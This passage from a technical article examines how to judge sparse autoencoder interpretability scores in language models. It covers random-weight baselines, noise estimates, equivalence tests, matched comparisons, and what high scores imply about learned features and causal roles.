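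Even the matching score needs a random baseline, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates for each property, which raises the score even if the dictionary is untrained. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also found that larger dictionaries tended to improve matching but worsen the response to controlled changes, and recommend moderate sizes.

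### When a random dictionary works equally well

A random dictionary's success isn't always a problem. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used SAEs to detect what fine-tuning changes inside Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded which pairs of latents, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. By their measure of distance, training the model briefly on examples of function calls changed this set by about 6%. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed were less than 4% apart.

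Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a random dictionary. The effect of fine-tuning, compared with the variation between runs of another training method, was as detectable as with the trained SAE. This is reassuring for them, since the effect doesn't depend on one particular SAE. But the detection isn't evidence that the SAE's latents are meaningful, because a large enough change in the activation vectors will show up in many sets of directions, including random ones.

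A random-dictionary control can support a claim about the language model and undermine one about the SAE. Researchers need the trained dictionary to do better than a random one if they report that "latent 4,211 tracks function calls, and fine-tuning strengthened it", but not if they report only that fine-tuning changed the activations.

### Choosing and running a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE under test, using several seeds where possible. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. At that rate, training one SAE and its three baselines would take about two days, and training three seeds of each would take about six days.

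If there is time for only one baseline, it should randomise the part of the SAE that the claim depends on:

| Claim | Most relevant baseline |
|---|---|
| SAE training produced latents that are easy to describe | Frozen encoder |
| The decoder directions can be used to change the model's behaviour | Frozen decoder |
| A good score requires directions close to the model's features | Soft-frozen decoder, with several limits |

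For the last of these, it helps to use limits such as 0.99, 0.95 and 0.8. If the score is already high at 0.99, the directions hardly needed to change. If it rises mainly between 0.95 and 0.8, the SAE depended on substantial learning.

The evaluator also needs to check that each baseline worked. One of the JumpReLU baselines for Llama, with a frozen decoder, explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, so beating it would be meaningless. The two SAEs should also have similar distributions of active latents per token and of latent density, since these can differ greatly even when the average L0 matches.

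Near misses and the token-only baseline are useful here too, since the trained and soft-frozen SAEs both scored about 0.9 with random negatives.

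## Comparing two scores fairly

Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90, and their soft-frozen SAE had 0.88. The 0.02 gap could reflect a real difference between the SAEs, but it could also come from the sample of latents or randomness in the scoring. Even a gap too large to be noise may only mean that one group contains more latents of an easy kind.

### Rescoring the same SAE

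The simplest way to measure noise is to score one SAE several times. David Chanin did this for SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026. Chanin ran the interpretability test five times on a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, using 1,000 newly sampled latents each time. The mean score was 0.839, and the standard deviation between runs, $s$, was 0.004. For two SAEs scored once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is then

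$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 0.004 \times 1.41 \approx 0.016$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The factor of 2.78 would be 1.96 if the evaluator knew the noise exactly instead of estimating it from five runs.

Averaging $S$ runs of each SAE replaces $\sqrt{2}$ with $\sqrt{2/S}$ and the 4 degrees of freedom with $2S-2$. The threshold falls to about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five, or 0.009 and 0.006 here. The text of Chanin's paper gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are lower than the values from the paper's formula.

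A difference of 0.016 is bigger than it looks, because always answering "inactive" already gives an accuracy of about 0.71 on SAEBench, and the SAE beats that baseline by only about 0.13. In a smaller test with 200 latents per SAE, Chanin compared a trained SAE with one that had random weights and almost the same L0. The trained SAE scored 0.790 and the random one 0.694, so the test easily separates an SAE that works from one that doesn't.

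Much of the noise probably comes from the choice of latents. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, sampling 1,000 latents produces a standard error of 0.004 in the mean, enough to account for all the noise that Chanin observed. Rescoring the same 1,000 latents lowered the standard deviation of the mean to 0.002. On three other SAEs, fixing the latents made little or no difference, but five runs are too few to measure such small values precisely.

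Rescoring fixed latents also can't show whether the sample was typical. Chanin's fixed sample averaged 0.846, which is 0.007 above the average for new samples, and rescoring the same latents more times would not remove that gap.

All these runs used the same pipeline. Scores from two papers can differ by much more than 0.016 because of differences in the corpus or in the models that write and judge the descriptions.

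### Similar SAEs and repeated training

The threshold applies to two particular SAEs. A claim that one design is better than another must also hold when researchers retrain the SAEs with different random seeds.

Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, in which nested groups of latents each learn to reconstruct the activation vector. The variants differed only in how many group sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each from three seeds and compared scores from nine points during training. The variant accounted for 16% of the variance in interpretability scores, the seed for 11%, and changes during training for 72%.

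Chanin counts the 16% as weak evidence of a difference, because noise alone would produce a share above 10% only about 2% of the time. But that calculation treats all 108 scores as independent, and scores from the same training run can be alike. An analysis of variance on the 12 training runs gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is also weak evidence. The three seeds had two different winners, which is the most likely number if all four variants are equally good, with a probability of 56%.

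Some of the 72% is real improvement during training, so comparing the variants at a single point in training might distinguish them better. Still, an evaluator who trains each variant once could easily pick the wrong one.

The score worked better on four SAEs that Chanin chose to be very different. Their average scores varied 1.8 times as much as one SAE's score varied randomly between checkpoints. This ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for a probing test with 113 datasets and 14.2 for reconstruction error. Chanin calls picking a winner from one checkpoint "roughly a coin flip" when the ratio is below 2. That is too pessimistic for comparing two SAEs, because at a ratio of 1.8, scores from one checkpoint would put a random pair in the right order about 84% of the time if both kinds of variation are normally distributed. However, Chanin trained each SAE only once, so some of the differences might disappear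 with new seeds.

### Steady averages and unsteady latents

An average over many latents can be precise even when their individual scores are not, but only if their errors are largely independent. Suppose latent $i$ gets the score

$$s_{ir} = \theta_i + e_{ir} + c_r$$

in run $r$, where $\theta_i$ is its true score, $e_{ir}$ is an error that affects only this latent, and $c_r$ is an error shared by all latents in the run. If the evaluator rescores the same $n$ latents, the variance of their mean is

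$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \sigma_c^2$$

Chanin's standard deviation of 0.002 for 1,000 fixed latents is therefore compatible with an error of $0.002 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.06$ for each latent, or roughly one of the 14 answers in a SAEBench test. With errors of that size, the scores of two latents would have to differ by about 0.18 for their order to be reliable.

Scoring more latents doesn't reduce the shared error, which is probably why van der Ben and colleagues' average simulation scores varied so much between random draws. The error can also depend on the type of test. One of their Pythia latents had a detection score of 0.65 in all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

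### How many latents to score

For two independent samples of $n$ latents whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% margin of error on the difference in means is

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With 100 latents per group and a standard deviation of 0.12, the margin of error on the difference is 0.033. An observed difference of 0.02 would have an interval from −0.013 to 0.053. The table also shows the smallest true difference that the comparison would detect 80% of the time.

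| Latents per group | Margin if $\sigma = 0.12$ | Detectable difference if $\sigma = 0.12$ | Margin if $\sigma = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.083 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

Which column to use depends on the score. Across the four corpora that van der Ben and colleagues used for Pythia, the standard deviation was 0.09 to 0.14 for detection and 0.26 to 0.42 for simulation. A simulation study with a standard deviation of 0.30 needs about six times as many latents to be as precise as a detection study with a standard deviation of 0.12.

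To compare two explainers or two prompts, the evaluator can score the same latents both ways and average the differences. This multiplies the margin of error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.75 halves the margin, which is the same reduction as using four times as many latents.

For a claim about SAE designs, adding training runs can help more than adding latents. If the true average varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, scoring 1,000 latents from one run of each design gives a margin of 0.030, while scoring 200 latents from each of five runs per design gives about 0.016. An evaluator with only one run per design can't estimate the variation between runs, so the usual margin will be too small.

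### Showing that two scores are equal

If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Van der Ben and colleagues make this point about their own comparison of SAE designs, where small effects don't prove the designs are equivalent.

In an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter, and then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. At the 5% level, the two scores count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

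Suppose the observed difference is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.12, and $\delta$ is 0.03. With 100 latents per group, the 90% interval is −0.018 to 0.038, so the test is inconclusive. With 400 per group, it is −0.004 to 0.024, and the evaluator can call the scores equivalent. With very large samples, two scores can be both significantly different and equivalent if the difference is real but too small to matter.

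If the true difference is zero, the number of latents per group needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about

$$n = \frac{17.1\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.12, showing equivalence requires 99 latents for a margin of 0.05, 274 for 0.03 and 617 for 0.02. A sample of 100 could never show equivalence to within 0.02, because the confidence interval would be wider than the allowed range.

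The margin should reflect the range the score covers in practice. In the small printed sample from Heap and colleagues, the trained Pythia-6.9B averaged 0.85 and the noise control averaged 0.49. A margin of 0.05 would be 14% of the range between them, which seems reasonable for a claim that random and trained models score about the same. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can make almost any pair count as equivalent.

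### Matching latents before comparing them

Two groups can also have similar averages because they contain different kinds of latents. In this invented example, an evaluator scores 200 latents from a trained model and 200 from a random one, then sorts them by activation density and token entropy:

| Latents | Trained: share | Trained: mean score | Random: share | Random: mean score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
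| Rare, low entropy | 25% | 0.93 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Rare, high entropy | 35% | 0.84 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Frequent, low entropy | 10% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Frequent, high entropy | 30% | 0.74 | 5% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| All | 100% | 0.835 | 100% | 0.849 | −0.014 |

The trained model scores higher in every bin, although the overall means are too close to tell apart. Its average is lower because 65% of its latents are in the two high-entropy bins, where latents are harder to describe, compared with 15% of the random model's. Sorting by density alone would not have shown this, because the two models' rare latents average 0.88 and 0.87, and their frequent latents average 0.77 and 0.80.

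The size of the matched gap depends on how the bins are weighted. Weighting them by the trained model's shares gives 0.107, and weighting them by the random model's shares gives 0.045. The 0.107 figure estimates how much higher the trained model's latents score than the random model's latents of the same kind, but it relies heavily on bins where the random model has few latents, with only ten in the last bin. If scores within each bin have a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% margin on the 0.107 estimate is 0.034.

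Sorting latents by type can also shrink an apparent effect. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* examined whether latents that recur in SAEs with different seeds match known properties of proteins better. For each property and layer, the researchers took the latent with the highest F1 score. Across these 735 latents, recurrence and F1 correlated at 0.51, but within a single type of property the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. Latents for a single amino acid, the protein equivalent of single-token latents, were both the most likely to recur and the best matches. Much of the overall correlation came from this difference between types.

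Density and token type can also be related. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents that don't recur across seeds are rarely active and respond to surface forms. Binning by density can therefore partly sort latents by type.

### When training changes the matching variable

Matching can remove the effect the evaluator is looking for. Token entropy is a clear example because training changes it. In Heap and colleagues' printed sample, more than half of the trained model's latents have higher entropy than any latent from the random models. Strict matching on entropy would discard these latents, including the ones for street addresses and surnames, which are some of the best evidence that the model learned something.

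In the invented example, the difference in the share of high-entropy latents, 65% versus 15%, is also a finding. The matched gap shows how well descriptions work for latents of the same kind, but not that training produced more of one kind.

The safest variables to match are the ones the evaluator controls, such as width, L0, the corpus and the way the test items are built. For variables that training can change, the evaluator should report the overall difference, the difference in each bin, the share of latents in each bin and the number of latents that had no match.

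### A formal test against random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing a result against many random models instead of one. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, some brain regions seemed to respond.

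The test needs a statistic $T$, such as the average interpretability score. The evaluator computes it for the trained model, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random models, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_b$ is the result for random model $b$. If the trained model were just another draw from the same distribution, $\hat{p}$ would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any $B$, but $\hat{p}$ can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so a result at the 5% level requires at least 19 random models.

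The paper applies the test to probes, with 100 random models in each of three experiments:

- **Sentiment in film reviews.** Every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random models. At the 5% level, this means at least five of the 100 random models matched or beat the trained one at each layer.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random models. The token embeddings already reveal much about parts of speech, and random layers preserve it.
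- **Locations of places.** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted latitude and longitude from place names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after random layers the figure was still 38%. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random models.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because BERT's advantage over the random models grew in later layers and the probes used only 1,000 sentences. The 25 standard deviations in the third experiment don't necessarily mean a large improvement. Random models can differ so little from one another that a modest improvement is many standard deviations, so the evaluator should also report the improvement itself.

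The test takes more compute for interpretability scores than for probes, because each random model needs its own SAE. Heap and colleagues needed roughly 10 GPU-hours per version of Pythia-1B, so 19 random models would take about 190 GPU-hours. For Pythia-6.9B, the total would be about 1,330 GPU-hours. Scoring more latents from fewer random models isn't a substitute, because the test's sample size is the number of models.

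*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests controls that take less compute, such as randomly rotating the activation vectors. Rotation wouldn't work as a control if the evaluator trained a new SAE on the rotated vectors. If $Q$ is a rotation, an SAE with encoder $W_E Q^\top$ and decoder $Q W_D$ has the same latent activations on $Qx$ as the original has on $x$, so its descriptions would score the same. Rotation is useful only if the evaluator keeps the original SAE, in which case it tests whether that SAE's directions fit the model.

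Testing every layer separately creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. Dividing the significance level by eight solves this but requires at least 159 random models. Choosing one statistic for all layers in advance, such as the average amount by which scores exceed the token-only baseline, requires far fewer.

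### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Difference | Both means, the difference and its 95% interval |
| Sample | Latents scored per group and the standard deviation of their scores |
| Scoring noise | Standard deviation across repeated runs, and whether the latents were the same each time |
| Training runs | Number of SAEs per design and the variation between them |
| Equivalence | The margin and when it was chosen, with the 90% interval |
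| Matching | Scores and shares for each bin, the weights, and the number of latents without a match |
| Random models | Type of randomisation, number of draws, p-value and size of the gap |
| Pipeline | Corpus, test items, explainer and scorer, and any differences between the groups |

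## Judging what a high score shows about the model

A reliable difference between two SAEs' average scores can be weak evidence about any particular latent. How much a high score shows about a latent depends on which of three claims it is meant to support: that the description predicts when the latent is active, that the latent tracks one coherent concept, or that the language model learned the concept in training.

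### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed besides a high score | What a random transformer adds |
|---|---|---|
| The description predicts when the latent is active | The score beats the best explanation-free rule, falls with shuffled descriptions and holds up against near misses | Nothing |
| The latent tracks one concept | The description doesn't join unrelated triggers, and it also works on a second corpus | A reference level for how often unrelated triggers pass |
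| The language model learned the concept | The score beats the token-only baseline and the scores of similar latents from a random transformer | The main comparison |

A high score on a random transformer does not undermine the first claim, because a description can be correct whatever the model's weights are. But a paper needs new evidence to move from the first claim to the third.

Some papers go further and claim that the model uses what the latent tracks. This differs from claiming that the model learned it, because a model may carry information that never affects its output, and it may use information that its layers didn't have to compute, such as the identity of the current token. Supporting a claim about use requires an experiment that changes the latent and measures the effect on the output.

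### How far a pass should move a belief

Suppose 80% of a trained model's latents score above some threshold, and 70% of a random model's latents do too. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular latent in the trained model reflects learning, and then sees that it passes. If $\pi$ is the reader's initial belief, $a$ is the pass rate of latents that reflect learning and $b$ is the pass rate of those that don't, Bayes' rule gives

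$$P(\text{learned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.7$, the belief rises from 50% to only 53%. This result depends on four assumptions:

- **The 80% describes latents that reflect learning.** If only half of the trained model's latents do, the 80% is an average over both kinds. With $b = 0.7$, $a$ must then be 0.9, and the belief rises to 56%.
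- **Unlearned latents pass equally often in both models.** Bricken and colleagues found that their random model had purer single-token latents than the trained one, so the true $b$ may be lower than 0.7.
- **The two rates are accurate.** With 100 latents from each model, the 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of 12 points.
- **The latent is a random draw.** A latent that a researcher picked for its clear description needs a different calculation.

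Relaxing the second assumption has limited benefit, because a test that most latents pass can't be strong evidence about any one of them. If $m$ is the share of the trained model's latents that pass, the belief that a passing latent is learned can't exceed $\pi/m$, because at most all the learned latents pass. Here the limit is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, regardless of the random model's results.

The same figures are more informative about the SAE as a whole. If latents that don't reflect learning pass at the random model's rate of 70%, at least a third of the trained model's latents must reflect learning for the overall rate to reach 80%.

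A more selective test can give much stronger evidence. In the small sample of latents that Heap and colleagues print for Pythia-6.9B, 4 of the trained model's 16 have both a fuzzing AUROC above 0.8 and a token entropy above 0.4, while none of the random models' 48 do. Even with none in 48, the true rate in random models could be about 6%. At that rate, passing both thresholds would still raise the probability that a latent reflects learning from 50% to about 81%, if 25% of latents that reflect learning pass. Sixteen latents are too few to make the 81% reliable, but the calculation shows why a high score is stronger evidence when combined with a measure that separates trained from random models.

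### When one latent has further evidence

An overlap between two sets of scores makes the score weak evidence of learning. It doesn't count against a latent that has other evidence behind it. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{learned} \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\text{not learned} \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid \text{learned})}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not learned})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid \text{learned})}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not learned})}$$

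provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group. Say $E_1$ is a pass on the interpretability test, with a ratio of 0.8/0.7. $E_2$ is an ablation, an experiment that removes the latent's contribution and finds the predicted change in output. If 60% of learned latents and 5% of the others would show this change, its ratio is 12. The belief rises from 50% to 93%, and without the interpretability score it would be 92%. The case for the latent rests almost entirely on the ablation, so the random model's high scores hardly affect it.

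Searching for such a latent weakens the evidence. Among 10,000 unlearned latents, about 500 would pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. A researcher who finds a latent this way should repeat the ablation on new prompts before reporting it. The researcher also can't simply multiply the two ratios if both results come from the same few passages.

### Where researchers stand

Heap and colleagues treat scores as useful but insufficient. They say they are not claiming that SAEs capture no more from trained transformers than from random ones. They also suggest that the chess models gave a clearer result because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely, so sparsity and meaning tend to go together even before a model has processed the text. If they are right, the problem is partly specific to language, where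 sparse patterns that people can name are easy to find.

Korznikov and colleagues also direct their criticism at the metrics, and write that their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". But they set a demanding standard. They argue that each latent has to correspond to something by itself, because researchers label, steer and edit latents one at a time. A group of latents that only encodes a concept together wouldn't meet this standard. They think their results are evidence against even this weaker possibility, because trained SAEs beat the best frozen baseline by only 3% to 8% when a probe uses five latents.

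Those percentages make the trained SAE's lead look smaller than it is. The gaps range from 7% to 18% of its advantage over chance. Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests also favour the trained SAE in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and causal editing. Their evidence supports the claim that the gaps are often small, but not that they are absent.

The developers of SAEs have not relied on scores alone. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition. First, people must be able to interpret when each latent is active, including on unusual text written to test the interpretation. Second, they must be able to interpret how changing the latent affects later computation, and this second interpretation must fit the first. Third, the latents together must account for a significant part of what the layer does. SAE training ignores effects on the output, so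 Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as an independent check.

Bricken and colleagues describe their detailed case studies as an existence proof that some latents are "functionally specific causal units". An existence proof needs only a few good examples, so a random model's high average score can't refute it, but it also can't show that a typical latent is like the examples. Their separate argument about typical latents relies partly on human ratings and automated scores, and the random-model results weaken it much more. They take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

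The most sceptical view is that SAEs mostly reflect the data. Researchers who use random baselines treat this as a possibility to test. Heap and colleagues write that scores may reflect simpler structure in the text or the architecture, which random weights preserve. Korznikov and colleagues built their baselines to check whether SAEs break down the model's mechanisms or exploit "spurious correlations in data". They also list Heap and colleagues' result under "spurious features". That label is harsher than Heap and colleagues' own reading, and it doesn't fit a random model's latent for "trainers", which may be uninteresting but isn't spurious.

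A latent can reflect both the data and the model, because a language model learns from data. A latent for sarcasm would reflect a pattern in text and also something the model had to work out. It is more useful to ask whether a latent tracks more than anyone could read off the input tokens, which the token-only baseline tests directly. The evidence so far supports the sceptics about many latents in random models and early layers, but not about every latent in a trained model, since the trained model's later layers contain well-described latents unlike any in the random models' printed samples.

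### Scoring a latent by its effects

Paulo and colleagues propose an intervention score, which tests whether a description fits what a latent does to the model's output. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the latent artificially strengthened. A scorer then judges how probable the description is given each continuation. If $y$ is the normal continuation of prompt $x$, $y'$ is the altered one and $d$ is the description, the score is

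$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p(d \mid y') - \log p(d \mid y)\right]$$

A score of 3 means that, on a logarithmic average, the altered text makes the description about 20 times as probable.

A strong enough intervention can make any latent look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat the same words. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each latent until the model's next-token probabilities had changed by a fixed amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They used 30 prompts per latent for scoring and 10 for writing the description. Each prompt ended at the first token that activated the latent, and the model then generated up to eight more tokens. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the descriptions from the tokens whose probability rose most.

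At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents got higher intervention scores than latents from an SAE with random weights, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Trained latents' scores also rose in later layers, while the random SAE's stayed low. This is good evidence that the trained directions have more describable effects than random ones. But a random SAE is an easy baseline, and trained SAEs also beat it on fuzzing. The experiment doesn't show that intervention scoring can distinguish a trained transformer's latents from a random transformer's, which fuzzing fails to do.

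Intervention and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation at layer 32. Paulo and colleagues conclude that some latents, such as the one that promotes words about reputation, are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. A low fuzzing score is therefore a poor reason to discard a latent. Each latent had two descriptions, one written from activating passages and one from changes in output, so the correlation doesn't mean that descriptions with high fuzzing scores are wrong about effects. The negative correlation may not hold elsewhere, since there was little correlation in layer 41 or in the early layers, where all intervention scores were low.

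### Well-scored descriptions that miss the causal role

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* checks whether descriptions with high scores also pass other tests. The researchers took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

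Only 64% of the text that fit a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fit the description. The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained real information but were much less accurate than their simulation scores suggested. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is weaker evidence against the simulation score than it seems, because all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weak when one variable hardly varies.

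A second experiment tested the neurons' causal role by swapping activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a group of neurons encodes the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers used tasks such as converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals. They ranked neurons by how well a description of the relevant concept had scored for each one, then swapped the activations of a growing share of the ranked neurons.

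On most tasks, the highest-ranked neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Descriptions about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than a ranking based on which neurons were most active on the relevant tokens and least active on others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

The activation ranking helped find neurons that mattered, which suggests that activations reveal more about causes than people often cite this work to show. The written descriptions and their scores lost most of that information. The researchers also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer, and they suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit. SAE latents might do better, so the experiment is a reason for caution about high scores, but it doesn't measure how often SAE descriptions fail.

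### Interpretability and steering

If interpretable latents correspond to things the model uses, SAEs with higher scores should also be better for steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by strengthening a latent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability with SAEBench. To test steering, they added a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model followed an instruction. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings.

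Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Sparsity probably explains part of the association. Within groups of SAEs with similar L0, the correlation averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. It was 0.54 in the sparsest group, which had about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative in the two densest groups. Each group had only 15 SAEs, so the individual values are less certain than the trend.

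Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. Average steering scores at least doubled for all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability score and its percentage improvement was −0.07, with an interval that included zero. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the latents that steer best.

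This conclusion doesn't follow from the percentage improvement. An SAE whose steering score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by 100%, although the second steers better both before and after selection. The right test would correlate interpretability with the steering score after selection. The study does show that an SAE's average interpretability score only weakly predicts its average steering score. Because it compares whole SAEs, it can't show whether a well-described latent steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE.

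### Reading a latent's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe latents without running any text through the model. They compare a latent's encoder weights with the token embeddings to see which input tokens should activate it. They compare its decoder direction with the matrix that produces next-token scores to see which output tokens it should promote. They also compare the latent with the next layer's attention weights to see whether it could affect which earlier tokens the model attends to.

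They call a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-ranked tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, about 26% of latents met all three conditions on the output side. The exact share means little because it fell from 50% to 10% as they tightened the thresholds. The pattern across layers was much more stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, early latents mostly detected input tokens and late ones mostly promoted output tokens. An explainer that sees only activating passages could easily miss which output tokens a latent promotes.

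Liu and Deng checked these predictions by setting a semantic latent to zero where it was most active and measuring the change in the model's score for the token that the weights linked to it most strongly. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic latent active at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

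The comparison favours the semantic latent in two ways. The researchers measured the effect on that latent's own token, which there was no reason to expect the other latent to affect. They also matched the lengths of the two decoder directions but not the activations. The semantic latent was at its peak, while the other may have been only weakly active, so removing the other may have changed much less. The semantic latents also changed the next-token probabilities more across the whole vocabulary, which answers the first objection but not the second. A fairer test would match the size of the contributions removed and measure each latent's effect on its own predicted token.

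Some latents mainly affected attention. In every layer tested, removing latents that the weights linked to a particular attention head changed that head's attention more than removing matched latents did, by a median factor of at least 9. An accurate description of the text that activates such a latent can still leave out its main function.

### Which of these tests a random model could pass

All four lines of evidence come from comparisons within trained language models. The table lists each comparison and what a random transformer could add.

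| Evidence | Comparison | What a random transformer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention score | Random SAE and shuffled descriptions | Little, because its output isn't readable text |
| Swapping neuron activations | Random neurons and neurons ranked by activation | Nothing, because the model must be able to do the task |
| Interpretability against steering | Other SAEs | A check on the interpretability scores only |
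| Weight-based roles | Matched latents in the same model | A demanding test, especially with trained embeddings |

Bricken and colleagues compared effects on next tokens between a trained model and a random one, but the random model was bound to fail because its weights had been shuffled. For tests that depend on sensible output, random directions or matched latents in the trained model are more informative baselines.

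The weight-based test is different, because a random transformer might pass it. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score next tokens. If an evaluator randomised all its layers but kept this matrix, the current token's embedding could still reach the output through the residual stream. An SAE latent for "trainers" might then point along that embedding. Its highest-ranked tokens would be variants of the same word, and removing it would lower the model's score for "trainers" as the next token. The latent would look semantic and have a real causal effect even though the layers were random. Weight-based roles and ablation effects should therefore not count as evidence of learned computation until this control is shown to pass much less often than the trained model.

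Swapping activations has a related limitation. Even if a model can name the next year, swapping the activations of first-layer neurons may only replace the representation of "2023" with that of "2000", and later layers would still find the next year. The experiment shows that the model uses those neurons, but the token-only baseline is still needed to show that they carry information beyond the current token.

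### Rewriting a published style of claim

According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier work has taken strong results on standard metrics as evidence that SAEs learn a model's true features. Applied to their own trained SAE, a claim in that style might read:

> Our SAE learned meaningful features of Gemma 2 2B, with an average interpretability score of 0.90.

The evidence supports a longer and more modest statement:

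We sampled 200 latents from one SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, leaving out those that were almost never active. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each latent, then used it to tell activating passages from random ones with an average accuracy of 90%, where chance is 50%. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed within 37° of their random starting directions averaged 88%.

The second version uses "latents" because the test doesn't establish that each one represents a single feature. It omits "meaningful" because testing on random passages rarely reveals when a description is too broad, and "learned" because the comparison is with a restricted SAE on the same trained model. Testing near misses and checking for unrelated triggers could justify saying that the latents track specific concepts. Saying that Gemma learned those concepts would require scores clearly above those of both the token-only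 baseline and similar latents from a Gemma with random weights. Saying that Gemma uses them would also require ablations with fair controls.
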